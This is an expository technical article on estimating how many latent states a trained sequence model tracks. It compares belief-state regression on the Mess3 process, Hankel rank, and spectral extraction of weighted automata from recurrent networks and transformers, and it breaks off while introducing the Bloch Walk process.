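# Estimating how many latent states a trained sequence model tracks

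## Latent states and the activations that carry them

The latent state of a sequence is the hidden condition on which its future depends. For daily temperatures it might be the season, and for keystrokes it might be the word the typist has in mind. A program that predicts such a sequence well has to keep some equivalent of that condition, in the form of a summary of the past from which the probability of every continuation can be computed. Estimating the dimensionality of the latent state in a trained neural network means finding the size of that summary, measured as a number of independent coordinates or as a number of distinct states.

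Some researchers look for the directions in which the network's activations vary most. Others make a table of its predictions, with a row for each past and a column for each future, and compute the table's rank. Still others fit a model with more hidden variables than it should need and penalise the surplus. These methods can give different answers, partly because of noise and partly because they count different things.

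### Sequence models and their activations

A sequence model takes the symbols so far, called its context, and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. The symbols are usually called tokens, and in a language model they are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The model receives only the tokens, without a description of the process that generated them.

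A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. The activations at a given layer and position form one vector, whose length the designer chooses before training. A vector of 64 numbers is a point in a 64-dimensional space, so each context produces one point, and the question of dimensionality is partly about the shape of the cloud these points form.

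Where to look for the cloud depends on the model's design. A recurrent network updates a single hidden vector as each token arrives, so that vector must carry everything the network retains about the past. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can draw on the whole context at every position. Its layers pass information through the residual stream, a running activation vector at each position. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of transformers, describes how each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back. After the last layer, a final linear map turns the stream into scores for the next token.

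Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* that a recurrent network must carry forward everything that later updates will need, whereas a transformer can recompute its summary from the context when it makes a prediction. A transformer's state may therefore be present at one layer and missing from another.

### Hidden Markov models and belief states

To check an estimate, an experimenter needs sequences whose latent states are already known. The standard source is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which moves at random among a finite set of unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. The probability of each move depends only on the current state.

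A small HMM with the name Mess3 has become the usual test case, largely through Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. It has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In their version the process stays where it is with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that belongs to the state it has arrived in with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. Multiplying the two kinds of probability gives one matrix per token. For A it is

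$$T^{(A)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9\times 0.85&0.05\times 0.075&0.05\times 0.075\\0.05\times 0.85&0.9\times 0.075&0.05\times 0.075\\0.05\times 0.85&0.05\times 0.075&0.9\times 0.075\end{pmatrix}$$

where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* and emitting A on the way. The top left entry, for example, comes to 0.765.

An observer who knows these matrices but sees only the tokens cannot be sure which state the process is in. The best available summary is a probability for each state, and this distribution is the belief state. Bayes' rule says how to revise it. Write the present belief as a row vector η, multiply by the matrix of the token that has just appeared, and divide by the total so that the result adds up to one:

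$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here **1** is a column of ones, which does the adding up.

Before the first token, the three states of Mess3 are equally likely, so η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is A, the columns of the matrix for A sum to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and a third of each is 0.2833, 0.025 and 0.025. These add up to 1/3, the probability the observer had assigned to A. Dividing by that total gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A would raise the first entry to about 0.975. If the second token is B instead, the belief becomes roughly (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), while B followed by A gives (0.593, 0.355, 0.052). Token counts are therefore not enough to determine the belief in Mess3, because it also depends on the order of the tokens.

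Each belief consists of three probabilities, and any two of them fix the third. All possible beliefs therefore lie in a plane, and since no probability can be negative, they fill only a triangle in it. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. By the same argument, beliefs about *n* states vary in at most *n* − 1 dimensions, and the shape they fill is called a simplex.

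Mess3 has three hidden states, which are the corners of a triangle. There are far more possible beliefs about which state the process is in, and each is a point in the triangle. Every new token moves the current belief to another point, and the set of reachable points forms a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

### Rank and singular values

The beliefs after a single token also make a convenient first example of a rank. Take the three beliefs that follow A, B and C, subtract the centre of the triangle from each, and rescale to whole numbers. One belief per row, this gives

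$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The third row is the negative of the sum of the first two, which are linearly independent, so the matrix has rank two. This matches the two dimensions of the triangle.

Singular values also measure how strong each direction is. A direction's strength is the square root of the sum of the rows' squared coordinates along it. The first singular value is the greatest strength of any direction, the second is the greatest among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. For this matrix the singular values are 3, 3 and 0. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, which here is 2.

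Changing the top left entry from 2 to 2.1 makes the singular values about 3.07, 3 and 0.033. The rank rises to three, although the new direction is some ninety times weaker than the others. Data from a trained network always contain disturbances like this, so their exact rank is usually as large as the matrix permits and is useless as a count. An estimator therefore needs a rule for which small singular values to disregard.

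### The experiment on Mess3

The idea that a network's activations might hold beliefs is older than the Mess3 work. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) reported that as recurrent networks learned to estimate the value of actions, their hidden vectors came to correlate with beliefs about the variables that mattered for acting well. In 2024, an experiment by Shai and colleagues turned the question into one about the geometry of the activations, and much of the later work builds on it.

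They trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences, with at most ten tokens of context. Then they ran every possible sequence through it and recorded the residual stream after the last layer. For each context they also computed the true belief with the update rule, which paired a vector *a* of 64 activations with a vector *b* of three probabilities. They used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and offset *c* that bring *Wa* + *c* closest to *b*.

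The fit was close (mean squared error about 0.0004), and a plot of the fitted points reproduced the fractal inside its triangle. The fractal still appeared when the team fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, but the points collapsed to the centre when they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts. The error also fell steadily during training.

A second process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match). It has five hidden states and 36 distinct beliefs, which lie in four dimensions. Many of those beliefs imply the same odds for the next token and differ only about later ones. No single layer of the transformer represented the beliefs well, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the fitted points closely matched distances between true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect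 match) but only poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore retained more information than it needed to predict the next token, and examining only the final layer would have missed some of it.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) later found matching belief geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers.

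None of this estimates an unknown number of states, because the regression was fitted to the true beliefs, which came from an HMM the experimenters had written themselves. In an online comment on the method, Shai described the target vectors as "3D (really 2D)". The three target numbers always add up to one, so the least-squares fit can only produce points in a plane, whatever the activations look like. The experiment therefore tested the pattern of points within the plane, not the number of dimensions, and that pattern matched the one formed by the true beliefs.

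The same holds for larger cases. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used a hidden variable with eight states to steer a language model as it wrote ordinary prose, trained a second model on the output, and regressed that model's activations on the computed beliefs. The best layer reached an R² of 0.49, which is respectable evidence that the model tracks the variable, but the seven dimensions of the belief simplex came from the experiment's design.

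A regression can also fit well when the network has learned little. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small transformers on four-state HMMs and obtained an R² of 0.925 for beliefs when the tokens were informative. A transformer with random weights did almost as well, and a bare record of the last four tokens did slightly better. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between estimated and true beliefs was 0.029 with training, 0.032 with random weights, and 0.027 for the token record. If a belief depends mostly on recent tokens, a regression can recover it from anything that retains those tokens. The evidence for learning is better on Mess3, where the error fell during training and Riechers and colleagues found poor fits for random networks. Together, these findings suggest that every such experiment should include an untrained control.

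One observation on Mess3 comes closer to a count. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025) found the principal components of a one-layer transformer's activations, the directions of greatest variance, without using the true beliefs. A few dimensions captured the activations well, and in the final layer the leading components showed the belief triangle.

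### The quantities to count

Five different numbers pass for the dimensionality of a latent state. For Mess3 and the 2024 transformer they are as follows.

| Quantity | What it counts | Mess3 |
|---|---|---|
| Room available | Coordinates of the activation vector | 64 |
| Span dimension | Linear directions in which the activations vary appreciably | Depends on the threshold for "appreciably" |
| Smallest predictive state | Numbers that a linear machine must carry to give the probability of every future | 3, of which 2 are free once they sum to one |
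| Discrete states | Hidden states of the generating process | 3 |
| Directions used | Directions along which a change in the activations changes the predictions | Requires an intervention to find out |

The number of dimensions available to a model is the easiest quantity to know and the least informative about how many states it tracks. Shai and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a model with the lowest possible loss needs as many residual-stream dimensions as the smallest generating model has states. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained a transformer of width 120 on five independent processes at once. Beliefs about the joint state would vary in 242 dimensions, but about ten dimensions carried 95 per cent of the variance in the activations, which is enough to track each process separately.

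For Mess3, the number of discrete states equals the size of the smallest predictive state. But Riechers and colleagues also studied a process that no HMM with finitely many states can generate, even though a vector of three numbers predicts it exactly. The size of the smallest linear state is called the Hankel rank, and it has its own method of calculation.

The variance in a direction also need not reflect how much the network uses it. Li and colleagues took trained networks, shrank a set of directions to a tenth of their size and adjusted the next step of the computation to compensate. The share of variance in those directions fell twenty- to a hundredfold, but their effect on the output and the accuracy with which a regression could decode them stayed the same. Conversely, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found information in the early layers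 of language models that a regression can decode but later layers bypass.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) repeated the least-squares fit on the original 2024 transformer and again found a near-perfect triangle. But when they moved the activations along the fitted plane in ways that should have changed the belief, the predictions hardly changed. More than nine-tenths of the regression's squared weight was on a single direction in which the activations barely vary (a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸). They then searched for the plane with the best effect on the predictions. The larger of the two angles between this plane and the fitted one was 89.8 degrees. Interventions in the second plane brought the predictions to within a mean squared error of 0.002 of the correct ones, compared with 0.21 for the first. The network therefore does contain the beliefs and act on them, but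 through different directions from those in the original fit. However, they had set the number of directions in the search to two in advance, to match the belief triangle.

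## The smallest state that predicts equally well: Hankel rank

The regressions onto beliefs all took their number of dimensions from a process the experimenters already knew. Computing the Hankel rank requires only the values the network gives to many sequences, without knowledge of the process or access to the activations. If a table of these values is large enough and its entries are exact, its rank is the number of coordinates in the smallest linear machine that gives the same values.

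### Weighted automata

The linear machine in question is a weighted automaton, which assigns a number to every sequence. It consists of a starting row vector α, a square matrix $A_x$ for each symbol *x*, and a final column vector β. Its state is a row vector that begins as α. Each symbol multiplies the state by that symbol's matrix, and at the end β turns the state into a single number:

$$f(w)=\alpha\,A_{w_1}A_{w_2}\cdots A_{w_n}\,\beta$$

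The automaton's size is the length of its state vector. Researchers call this length the number of states, although the vector can take infinitely many values.

Mess3 is a weighted automaton with α = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the three token matrices, and a column of ones for β. *f*(*w*) is the probability that a sequence begins with *w*, and the state is the belief before it is divided by its total. Every HMM is a weighted automaton in the same way. Weighted automata can also have negative entries, and those that still give every sequence a valid probability are called generalised HMMs.

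Physicists use the same construction under the name "uniform matrix product state". *Parameterized equivalence checking of quantum circuit generators via weighted automata* (2026) uses a single automaton to represent a family of quantum circuits of every size.

### The Hankel matrix and its rank

The Hankel matrix of a function *f* has a row for each past *p* and a column for each future *s*. Each entry is the value of the two joined together:

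$$H[p,s]=f(ps)$$

The entry for the past "a" and the future "ab" is the same as the entry for the past "aa" and the future "b", since both give "aab". There are infinitely many pasts and futures, so the full matrix is infinite.

As an example, let *f*(*w*) be the number of a's in *w*, where *w* is any sequence of a's and b's. With the pasts and futures empty, a and aa, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\1&2&3\\2&3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

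The third row is twice the second minus the first, so the rank is 2. Longer sequences do not raise the rank, because the entry for a past with *k* a's and a future with *m* a's is *k* + *m*, so every row is the first row plus a multiple of (1, 1, 1, …).

The counter can reach any whole number, so a machine with a separate discrete state for each distinct row would need infinitely many states. But the rank is the number of linearly independent rows, which is only two.

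Some weighted automaton computes *f* if and only if the Hankel matrix of *f* has finite rank, and that rank is the number of states in the smallest such automaton. Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved this theorem, and Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021) state it in *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*.

### Why the theorem holds

One direction is short. Suppose that an automaton with *n* states computes *f*, and split its calculation where the past ends and the future begins:

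$$f(ps)=(\alpha A_p)\,(A_s\beta)$$

Here $A_p$ is the product of the matrices for the symbols of *p*, and $A_s$ is the same for *s*. The first bracket is a row of *n* numbers that depends only on the past, and the second is a column of *n* numbers that depends only on the future. Stacking the rows gives a matrix *P*, and placing the columns side by side gives a matrix *S*. Then *H* = *PS*, and since *P* has *n* columns, the rank of *H* is at most *n*. *Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob* (2026) gives the same argument for any function that is a scalar product of a vector for the past and a vector for the future. For the counter, the vectors (1, *k*) and (*m*, 1) have the scalar product *k* + *m*.

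The converse builds an automaton from the table. If *H* has rank *n*, choose *n* independent columns, belonging to the futures $s_1,\dots,s_n$. Let the state after a past *p* be the list of its entries in those columns:

$$v(p)=\big(f(ps_1),\dots,f(ps_n)\big)$$

Every other column is a fixed linear combination of the chosen ones, so the list *v*(*p*) determines all of row *p*. When a symbol *x* arrives, the new entries are $f(pxs_i)$. These already appear in row *p*, under the futures $xs_i$, so they are fixed linear combinations of the entries of *v*(*p*), and the coefficients form the matrix $A_x$. The coefficients for the empty future's column form β, and α is *v* of the empty past.

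For the counter, we can use two futures, the empty string and a. After *k* a's, the state is the pair of predictions (*k*, *k* + 1). Reading another a changes the state from (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, 2*y* − *x*), reading a b leaves it unchanged, and the output is *x*.

The pair (1, *k*) would work equally well as a state. Applying any invertible linear map to the state gives another automaton with the same outputs, so the table determines only the number of coordinates. Even a network that stored exactly this state could store it in any linear coordinate system.

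The rank of Mess3 takes only nine probabilities to establish. With the pasts and futures empty, A and B, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.3333&0.3333\\0.3333&0.2246&0.0544\\0.3333&0.0544&0.2246\end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are about 1.233, 0.170 and 0.046. None is zero, so the rank is at least three, and the three-state HMM shows that it is at most three. (Some other HMMs have a rank below their number of states.)

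Dividing each row by its first entry turns it into the probabilities of the futures given that past. This changes the singular values but leaves the rank at three.

### Which pasts and futures to include

We can fill in only a finite block of the Hankel matrix. Deleting rows and columns cannot raise a matrix's rank, so a block with exact entries has at most the rank of the full matrix.

The undercount can be severe. Let *f* be 1 for the sequence aaaaaa and 0 for every other sequence. The full Hankel matrix has rank 7, because the automaton must track how many of the six a's it has seen, from zero to six. But if the pasts and futures are limited to two symbols each, every entry is 0, so the rank is 0. Raising the limit to three, four, five and six symbols gives ranks of 1, 3, 5 and 7.

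Length six is enough here, and in general a function of rank *n* needs no past or future longer than *n* − 1 symbols. In the smallest automaton, the states reached after all pasts up to a given length span a space. If allowing one more symbol adds no new direction to this space, longer pasts add none either, because each further symbol applies a linear map to states already in the space. The dimension therefore grows by at least one with each extra symbol until it stops growing. It starts at 1, so it reaches *n* by length *n* − 1. The same argument applies to futures.

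Most of those sequences are unnecessary. Some set of *n* pasts and *n* futures is always enough, and three of each were enough for Mess3. In the literature, a basis is a choice of pasts and futures, and it is complete if its block has the full rank.

With an unknown network, nobody can be certain that a basis is complete. The usual check is to enlarge the block until the rank stops growing, but in the example of the six a's the rank stays at 0 for three lengths in a row before it rises. There is also no general way to check the finished automaton. Lacroce and colleagues cite Marzouk and de la Higuera, who showed that deciding whether a weighted automaton and a recurrent network are equivalent is at best intractable and may be undecidable.

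### The spectral algorithm

The algorithm for recovering an automaton from a block follows the proof of the converse, but uses singular vectors instead of hand-picked columns. *Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (Li, Rabusseau and Precup, 2017) describes it as a factorisation followed by a regression. It has five steps when applied to a trained network.

1. Choose a set of pasts and a set of futures, both including the empty sequence.
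2. Query the network on every past joined to every future, and enter the values in *H*. For each symbol *x*, fill a second table $H_x$ with the values *f*(*pxs*), in which *x* stands between past and future.
3. Compute the singular values and vectors of *H*, which write it as $UDV^\top$ with the singular values on the diagonal of *D*.
4. Choose a number *r*, keep the *r* largest singular values and discard the rest. Set $P=U_rD_r$ and $S=V_r^\top$, so that *PS* is close to *H*.
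5. Recover the automaton from

$$\alpha=h_{\text{row}}S^{+},\qquad \beta=P^{+}h_{\text{col}},\qquad A_x=P^{+}H_xS^{+}$$

Here $h_{\text{row}}$ is the row for the empty past, $h_{\text{col}}$ is the column for the empty future, and the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that are not square. The formula for $A_x$ follows from $H_x=PA_xS$, which we get by splitting the calculation into the parts before, at and after *x*.

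For the counter, the pasts and futures empty and a are enough. The simplest factorisation is *H* times the identity matrix, so

$$A_a=H^{-1}H_a=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix takes (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, 2*y* − *x*), as before.

To compute *f*(*w*) from a network that predicts one token at a time, the experimenter multiplies the probabilities the network gives to each token of *w* in turn. If the vocabulary includes an end marker, multiplying by the marker's probability as well gives the probability that *w* is the complete sequence.

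### Where the small singular values come from

The spectral algorithm began as a way to learn from data, where each entry of the table is a sample frequency with a random error that shrinks as the sample grows. A trained network has no such error, because the same query returns the same probability each time, apart from rounding. If the table has more nonzero singular values than the process should produce, the extra ones come from the function the network computes, and more queries will not remove them.

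Imperfect learning is one cause. The network's probabilities differ slightly from those of the process, and nothing obliges the differences to have low rank.

The other cause is nonlinearity, which can produce surplus singular values even in a network that has learned its task perfectly. For example, suppose a recurrent network has a single hidden number *h*, which starts at 1. Each input symbol `a` replaces *h* with *h*/(1 + *h*), and the output is *h*. After *k* `a`'s the output is 1/(1 + *k*), so the table entry for a past of *k* `a`'s and a future of *m* `a`'s is 1/(1 + *k* + *m*). This table is the Hilbert matrix, whose blocks have full rank at every size, so the Hankel rank is infinite even though the network stores only one number. The singular values still fall quickly, and for pasts and futures of up to four `a`'s they are about 1.567, 0.209, 0.011, 0.0003 and 0.000003. A linear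 machine can therefore approximate this network closely with two or three coordinates, though it would need infinitely many to match it exactly.

Without nonlinearity, the network's width does limit the rank. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, proved that a weighted automaton with n states is equivalent to a second-order recurrent network with linear activations and n hidden units. (In a second-order network, the input symbol multiplies the hidden vector.) A linear network of this kind with 50 hidden units therefore has a Hankel rank of at most 50.

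Even a mild nonlinearity at the output changes the count. Li, Rabusseau and Precup square the output of an automaton with *k* states. Their construction has *k*² states, and they say the rank can be as high as *k*². The true maximum is *k*(*k* + 1)/2, because multiplying two state coordinates gives the same product in either order. Squaring the counter's output reaches this maximum, raising the rank from 2 to 3. Language models turn their final scores into probabilities with an exponential, which is a much stronger nonlinearity, so a table of the scores can have a different rank from a table of the probabilities.

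Step 4 therefore requires a judgement about where to cut. Rules designed for random errors in the entries do not apply directly, because the errors here are systematic.

### Extractions from recurrent networks

*Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) introduced a version of the algorithm that fills the table by querying a network, and tested it on 48 synthetic data sets and two real ones. *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach* (Eyraud and Ayache, 2021) extended the test to 62 data sets. Random finite-state machines, some of them HMMs, generated 48 of these for the PAutomaC competition. The other 14 came from the SPiCe competition and include natural language, software and biological sequences.

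For each data set, they trained a recurrent network to predict the next symbol and then queried it on tables of 100 to 3,000 pasts and as many futures. They extracted automata at many ranks and measured how often the automaton and the network disagreed about the most likely next symbol.

The choice of pasts and futures made a clear difference. On the synthetic problems, the average disagreement was 0.336 with random strings and 0.259 with strings sampled from the network. Larger tables usually helped too.

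In every case the singular values fell steeply, then levelled off in a long tail of very small values. Eyraud and Ayache cut off the values where the curve flattened, using the same slope threshold for every problem. The resulting ranks ranged from 4 to 34 on the synthetic data and from 4 to 165 on the rest. They concluded that the networks compute something close to a finite-state machine, even on data not generated by one.

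The steep fall is good evidence that a small linear machine captures most of the table. It is weaker evidence that the rank at the cut is the size of the state. Eyraud and Ayache describe the loss from using that rank as small, but in their detailed results it raises the disagreement by more than 0.1 on 25 of the 48 synthetic problems. These six problems show the range:

| Problem | Rank at the cut | Lowest disagreement at any rank | Increase at the cut |
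|---|---|---|---|
| PAutomaC 45 | 4 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| PAutomaC 4 | 13 | 0.177 | 0.003 |
| PAutomaC 41 | 7 | 0.045 | 0.432 |
| PAutomaC 47 | 9 | 0.231 | 0.593 |
| SPiCe 9 | 36 | 0.223 | 0.260 |
| SPiCe 7 | 4 | 0.830 | 0.009 |

On PAutomaC 45, a weighted automaton with four states reproduces the network's top choice almost perfectly. On PAutomaC 41, the network is also close to a weighted automaton, but one with far more than seven states, since the lowest disagreement came at rank 250. On SPiCe 7, no extracted automaton resembled the network, so the small increase at the cut means little. The lowest disagreement was below 0.2 on 21 of the 62 problems, and all 21 were synthetic.

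Setting the rank well above its best value made the automata worse. The formulas in step 5 divide by the singular values, so directions with tiny values can introduce large errors, which grow as the automaton multiplies its matrices over a long sequence. The best rank averaged about 175 and tended to rise with the size of the table. Because it depends on how many strings the experimenter queried, the best rank is hard to interpret as a property of the network.

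Eyraud and Ayache also found that the rank at the cut was close to the number of states in the machines that generated the synthetic data. This is encouraging, but they note that these machines can have more states than an equivalent weighted automaton needs, so the correct rank is not known exactly.

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, started from random weighted automata with 10, 15 or 20 states. They trained a two-layer recurrent network on 9,000 sequences scored by each automaton, then extracted a new automaton from each network. Their method begins with a small table and enlarges it by searching for sequences on which the current automaton and the network disagree. The network's hidden vectors guide the search, but the table holds only outputs.

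The extracted automata were accurate. On outputs scaled between 0 and 1, their mean squared error against the network averaged about 0.0004, a typical error of 0.02. But they were too large, generally with a few times as many states as the originals. In the setting with 20 states and 15 symbols, they averaged 38.2 states.

The rank of a block with exact entries cannot exceed the network's rank, so the surplus states must come from the function the network learned, which only approximated a 20-state automaton. The count also depends on the tolerance below which the method treats a singular value as zero. Okudono and colleagues report that a small tolerance can cause overfitting to short sequences and huge errors on long ones, while a large tolerance gives a rough automaton. Their program starts with a large tolerance and lowers it whenever the search returns the same counterexample twice.

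They also tried a function that no weighted automaton can compute. It gives 0 to a sequence with unbalanced parentheses and 1 − (1/2)^*N* to a balanced one, where *N* is the depth of nesting. If the pasts are runs of one, two, three or more opening parentheses and the futures are runs of closing parentheses, an entry is nonzero only when the two runs have the same length. This part of the table is therefore diagonal, with entries 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and has infinite rank.

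A light search extracted three states from a network trained on this function, and these states handled parentheses nested to a depth of one. A more thorough search extracted six states, which handled a depth of two. Each count mainly reflects how far the search went, so neither describes the network's state.

### The extension to transformers

The algorithm needs only a value for each sequence, so in principle it applies to a transformer without change. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (October 2026) extended it to a one-layer transformer. They first rewrite the layer's attention as a recurrent network, then apply the spectral algorithm, using all sequences up to a chosen length as both pasts and futures. Their proofs are sketches, and they ran no experiments.

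Attention computes a weighted average over the tokens so far, with weights that depend on a query vector from the latest token. The recurrent version accumulates this average and its normalising total token by token, but uses the latest token's query at every step. When another token arrives, the query changes and the calculation must restart from the first token. The accumulated totals are therefore not a summary of the past that later tokens can update, so their number does not measure the size of the latent state. The spectral step uses only the outputs, so it does not depend on this construction.

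Agarwal and colleagues also state that the automaton reproduces the network exactly, up to the chosen length, whenever the block has rank *r* and the algorithm keeps *r* singular values. That condition is too weak, as an example with a single symbol, a, shows. Suppose sequences of length 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 1, 1 and 5. With pasts and futures of at most one symbol, every entry of *H* is 1, so the rank is one. The entries of $H_a$ are 1, 1, 1 and 5, so the algorithm recovers $A_a=2$, and the automaton gives the sequence "a" a value of 2 instead of 1. The recovery is exact if the block has the same rank as the entire Hankel matrix, but we cannot check this from the block alone.

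The table grows exponentially with the maximum sequence length. Mess3 has three tokens, which gives 121 sequences of up to four tokens and a table of 14,641 entries that is easy to fill. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 2.5 billion sequences of up to two tokens, and the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Eyraud and Ayache kept the table manageable by sampling the pasts and futures, but sampling makes it harder to know whether the block is complete.

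### The best automaton of a given size

Keeping only the *r* largest singular values produces an automaton with *r* states, but not necessarily the best one. Approximate minimisation is the problem of finding the best one. Lacroce and colleagues take a network and a target size *k*, and look for the *k*-state automaton whose Hankel matrix is closest to the network's. They measure distance by the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the difference between the two matrices.

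A 1936 theorem of Eckart and Young shows that keeping only the *r* largest singular values of a matrix gives the closest possible approximation of rank *r*, at a distance equal to the (*r* + 1)th singular value. However, truncating a Hankel matrix this way usually produces a matrix that is not Hankel. An example is the earlier function 1/(1 + *k* + *m*), with the empty sequence, a and aa as both pasts and futures. If only one singular value is kept, the entry for the empty past and the future aa becomes 0.377, while the entry for the past a and the future a becomes 0.298. Both should be the value of the sequence aa, so no automaton has this table.

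For one-letter alphabets, Adamyan, Arov and Krein proved in 1971 that if finite-rank matrices can approximate the table arbitrarily well, some Hankel matrix of rank *k* is exactly as close to it as the rank-*k* truncation. Each singular value is therefore the error of the best automaton with a particular number of states. The third, for example, is the error of the best two-state automaton.

Lacroce and colleagues extended the method to networks whose Hankel matrix has infinite rank. They approximate this matrix with a sequence of finite-rank matrices, and the solutions converge to the best automaton of the chosen size. They call a one-letter alphabet a very limited setting, since a string of one repeated letter carries no information except its length. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) addresses the harder case of several letters.

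Eckart and Young's theorem still gives a lower bound on the error for any alphabet. The table of a *k*-state automaton has rank at most *k*, so it must differ from the network's table by at least the (*k* + 1)th singular value of the network's table. For the five-by-five block of 1/(1 + *k* + *m*), the bound for two states is only 0.011. For the parentheses function and any fixed number of states, the bound approaches 1 as the block grows.

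## Why the number of states, the rank and the activation dimension differ

Mess3 has three hidden states, a Hankel rank of 3 and beliefs that fit in a plane, so the correct count is roughly the same for every method. For other processes the counts differ much more, in one case by a factor of more than twenty, and noise and poor training don't cause the difference.

### A counter that restarts at ten

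Let *f*(*w*) be 1 if the number of a's in *w* is a multiple of ten, and 0 otherwise. A machine with discrete states needs ten states to compute *f*, one for each remainder when the number of a's is divided by ten, because any two remainders give different outputs after some number of further a's.

For the Hankel matrix, take the pasts and futures with zero to nine a's. An entry is 1 when the two counts add up to 0 or 10:

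$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row and every column of this table contains a single 1, so it is a permutation matrix. Its ten singular values are all 1, so its rank is 10. Longer pasts and futures only repeat the same rows and columns, so they don't raise the rank. By the Eckart-Young theorem, the table of any linear machine with fewer than ten states is at least 1 away from this one in spectral norm, which is no closer than a table of zeros.

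A neural network can do the same job with two hidden numbers. They start at the point (1, 0), and each *a* rotates the point by 36 degrees about the origin, so ten *a*'s return it to the start. The first coordinate, *x*, is 1 at the starting point and at most 0.809 at the other nine. A rectified linear unit, one of the most common components of neural networks, can then compute the output max(0, 10*x* − 9), which is 1 when the number of *a*'s is a multiple of ten and 0 otherwise. The ten hidden vectors lie on a circle and span two dimensions.

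To see what the linear machine does with its other eight dimensions, write θ for 36 degrees times the count. Then

$$f=\tfrac{1}{10}\left(1+2\cos\theta+2\cos2\theta+2\cos3\theta+2\cos4\theta+\cos5\theta\right)$$

A linear machine has to carry every term, which takes ten numbers in total. The constant takes one. Each of the next four terms takes two, the coordinates of a point that moves round a circle at its own speed. The last term takes one, which alternates between 1 and −1. The network carries only the first circle, because a nonlinear readout can compute the other terms from it: cos 2θ equals 2cos²θ − 1, and the remaining terms are also polynomials in cos θ.

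A network with a suitable nonlinear update could use even one dimension, storing the remainder as a single number from 0 to 9 and resetting it after 9. Precision limits this kind of packing. On the circle, the starting point and its nearest neighbours differ in their first coordinate by 0.19 when there are ten points, by 0.002 when there are a hundred, and by 0.00002 when there are a thousand. If each state has its own dimension, the distance between any two states stays the same however many there are. The number of dimensions a network uses may therefore depend on how much error it has to tolerate, as well as on how many states it tracks.

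Trained language models contain comparable arrangements. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) cites two examples. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models use a trigonometric representation for addition, and Gurnee and colleagues found that models represent character counts on curved manifolds.

### Three numbers in place of infinitely many states

The modulo-10 counter's rank equals its number of states, but in a generalised HMM the rank can be far smaller than the number of hidden states. The state of such a model is a predictive vector. Like a belief, this vector determines the probabilities of all futures, but its entries need not be probabilities. It is updated by the same rule as a belief.

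The Bloch Walk, which Riechers and colleagues introduced, has four tokens, 0 to 3, and a state of the form (1, *x*, *z*), where (*x*, *z*) is a point in a disc of radius 1. With the settings from their experiments, the matrix for token 0 is

$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0&0.069\\0&-0.240&0\\0.069&0&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

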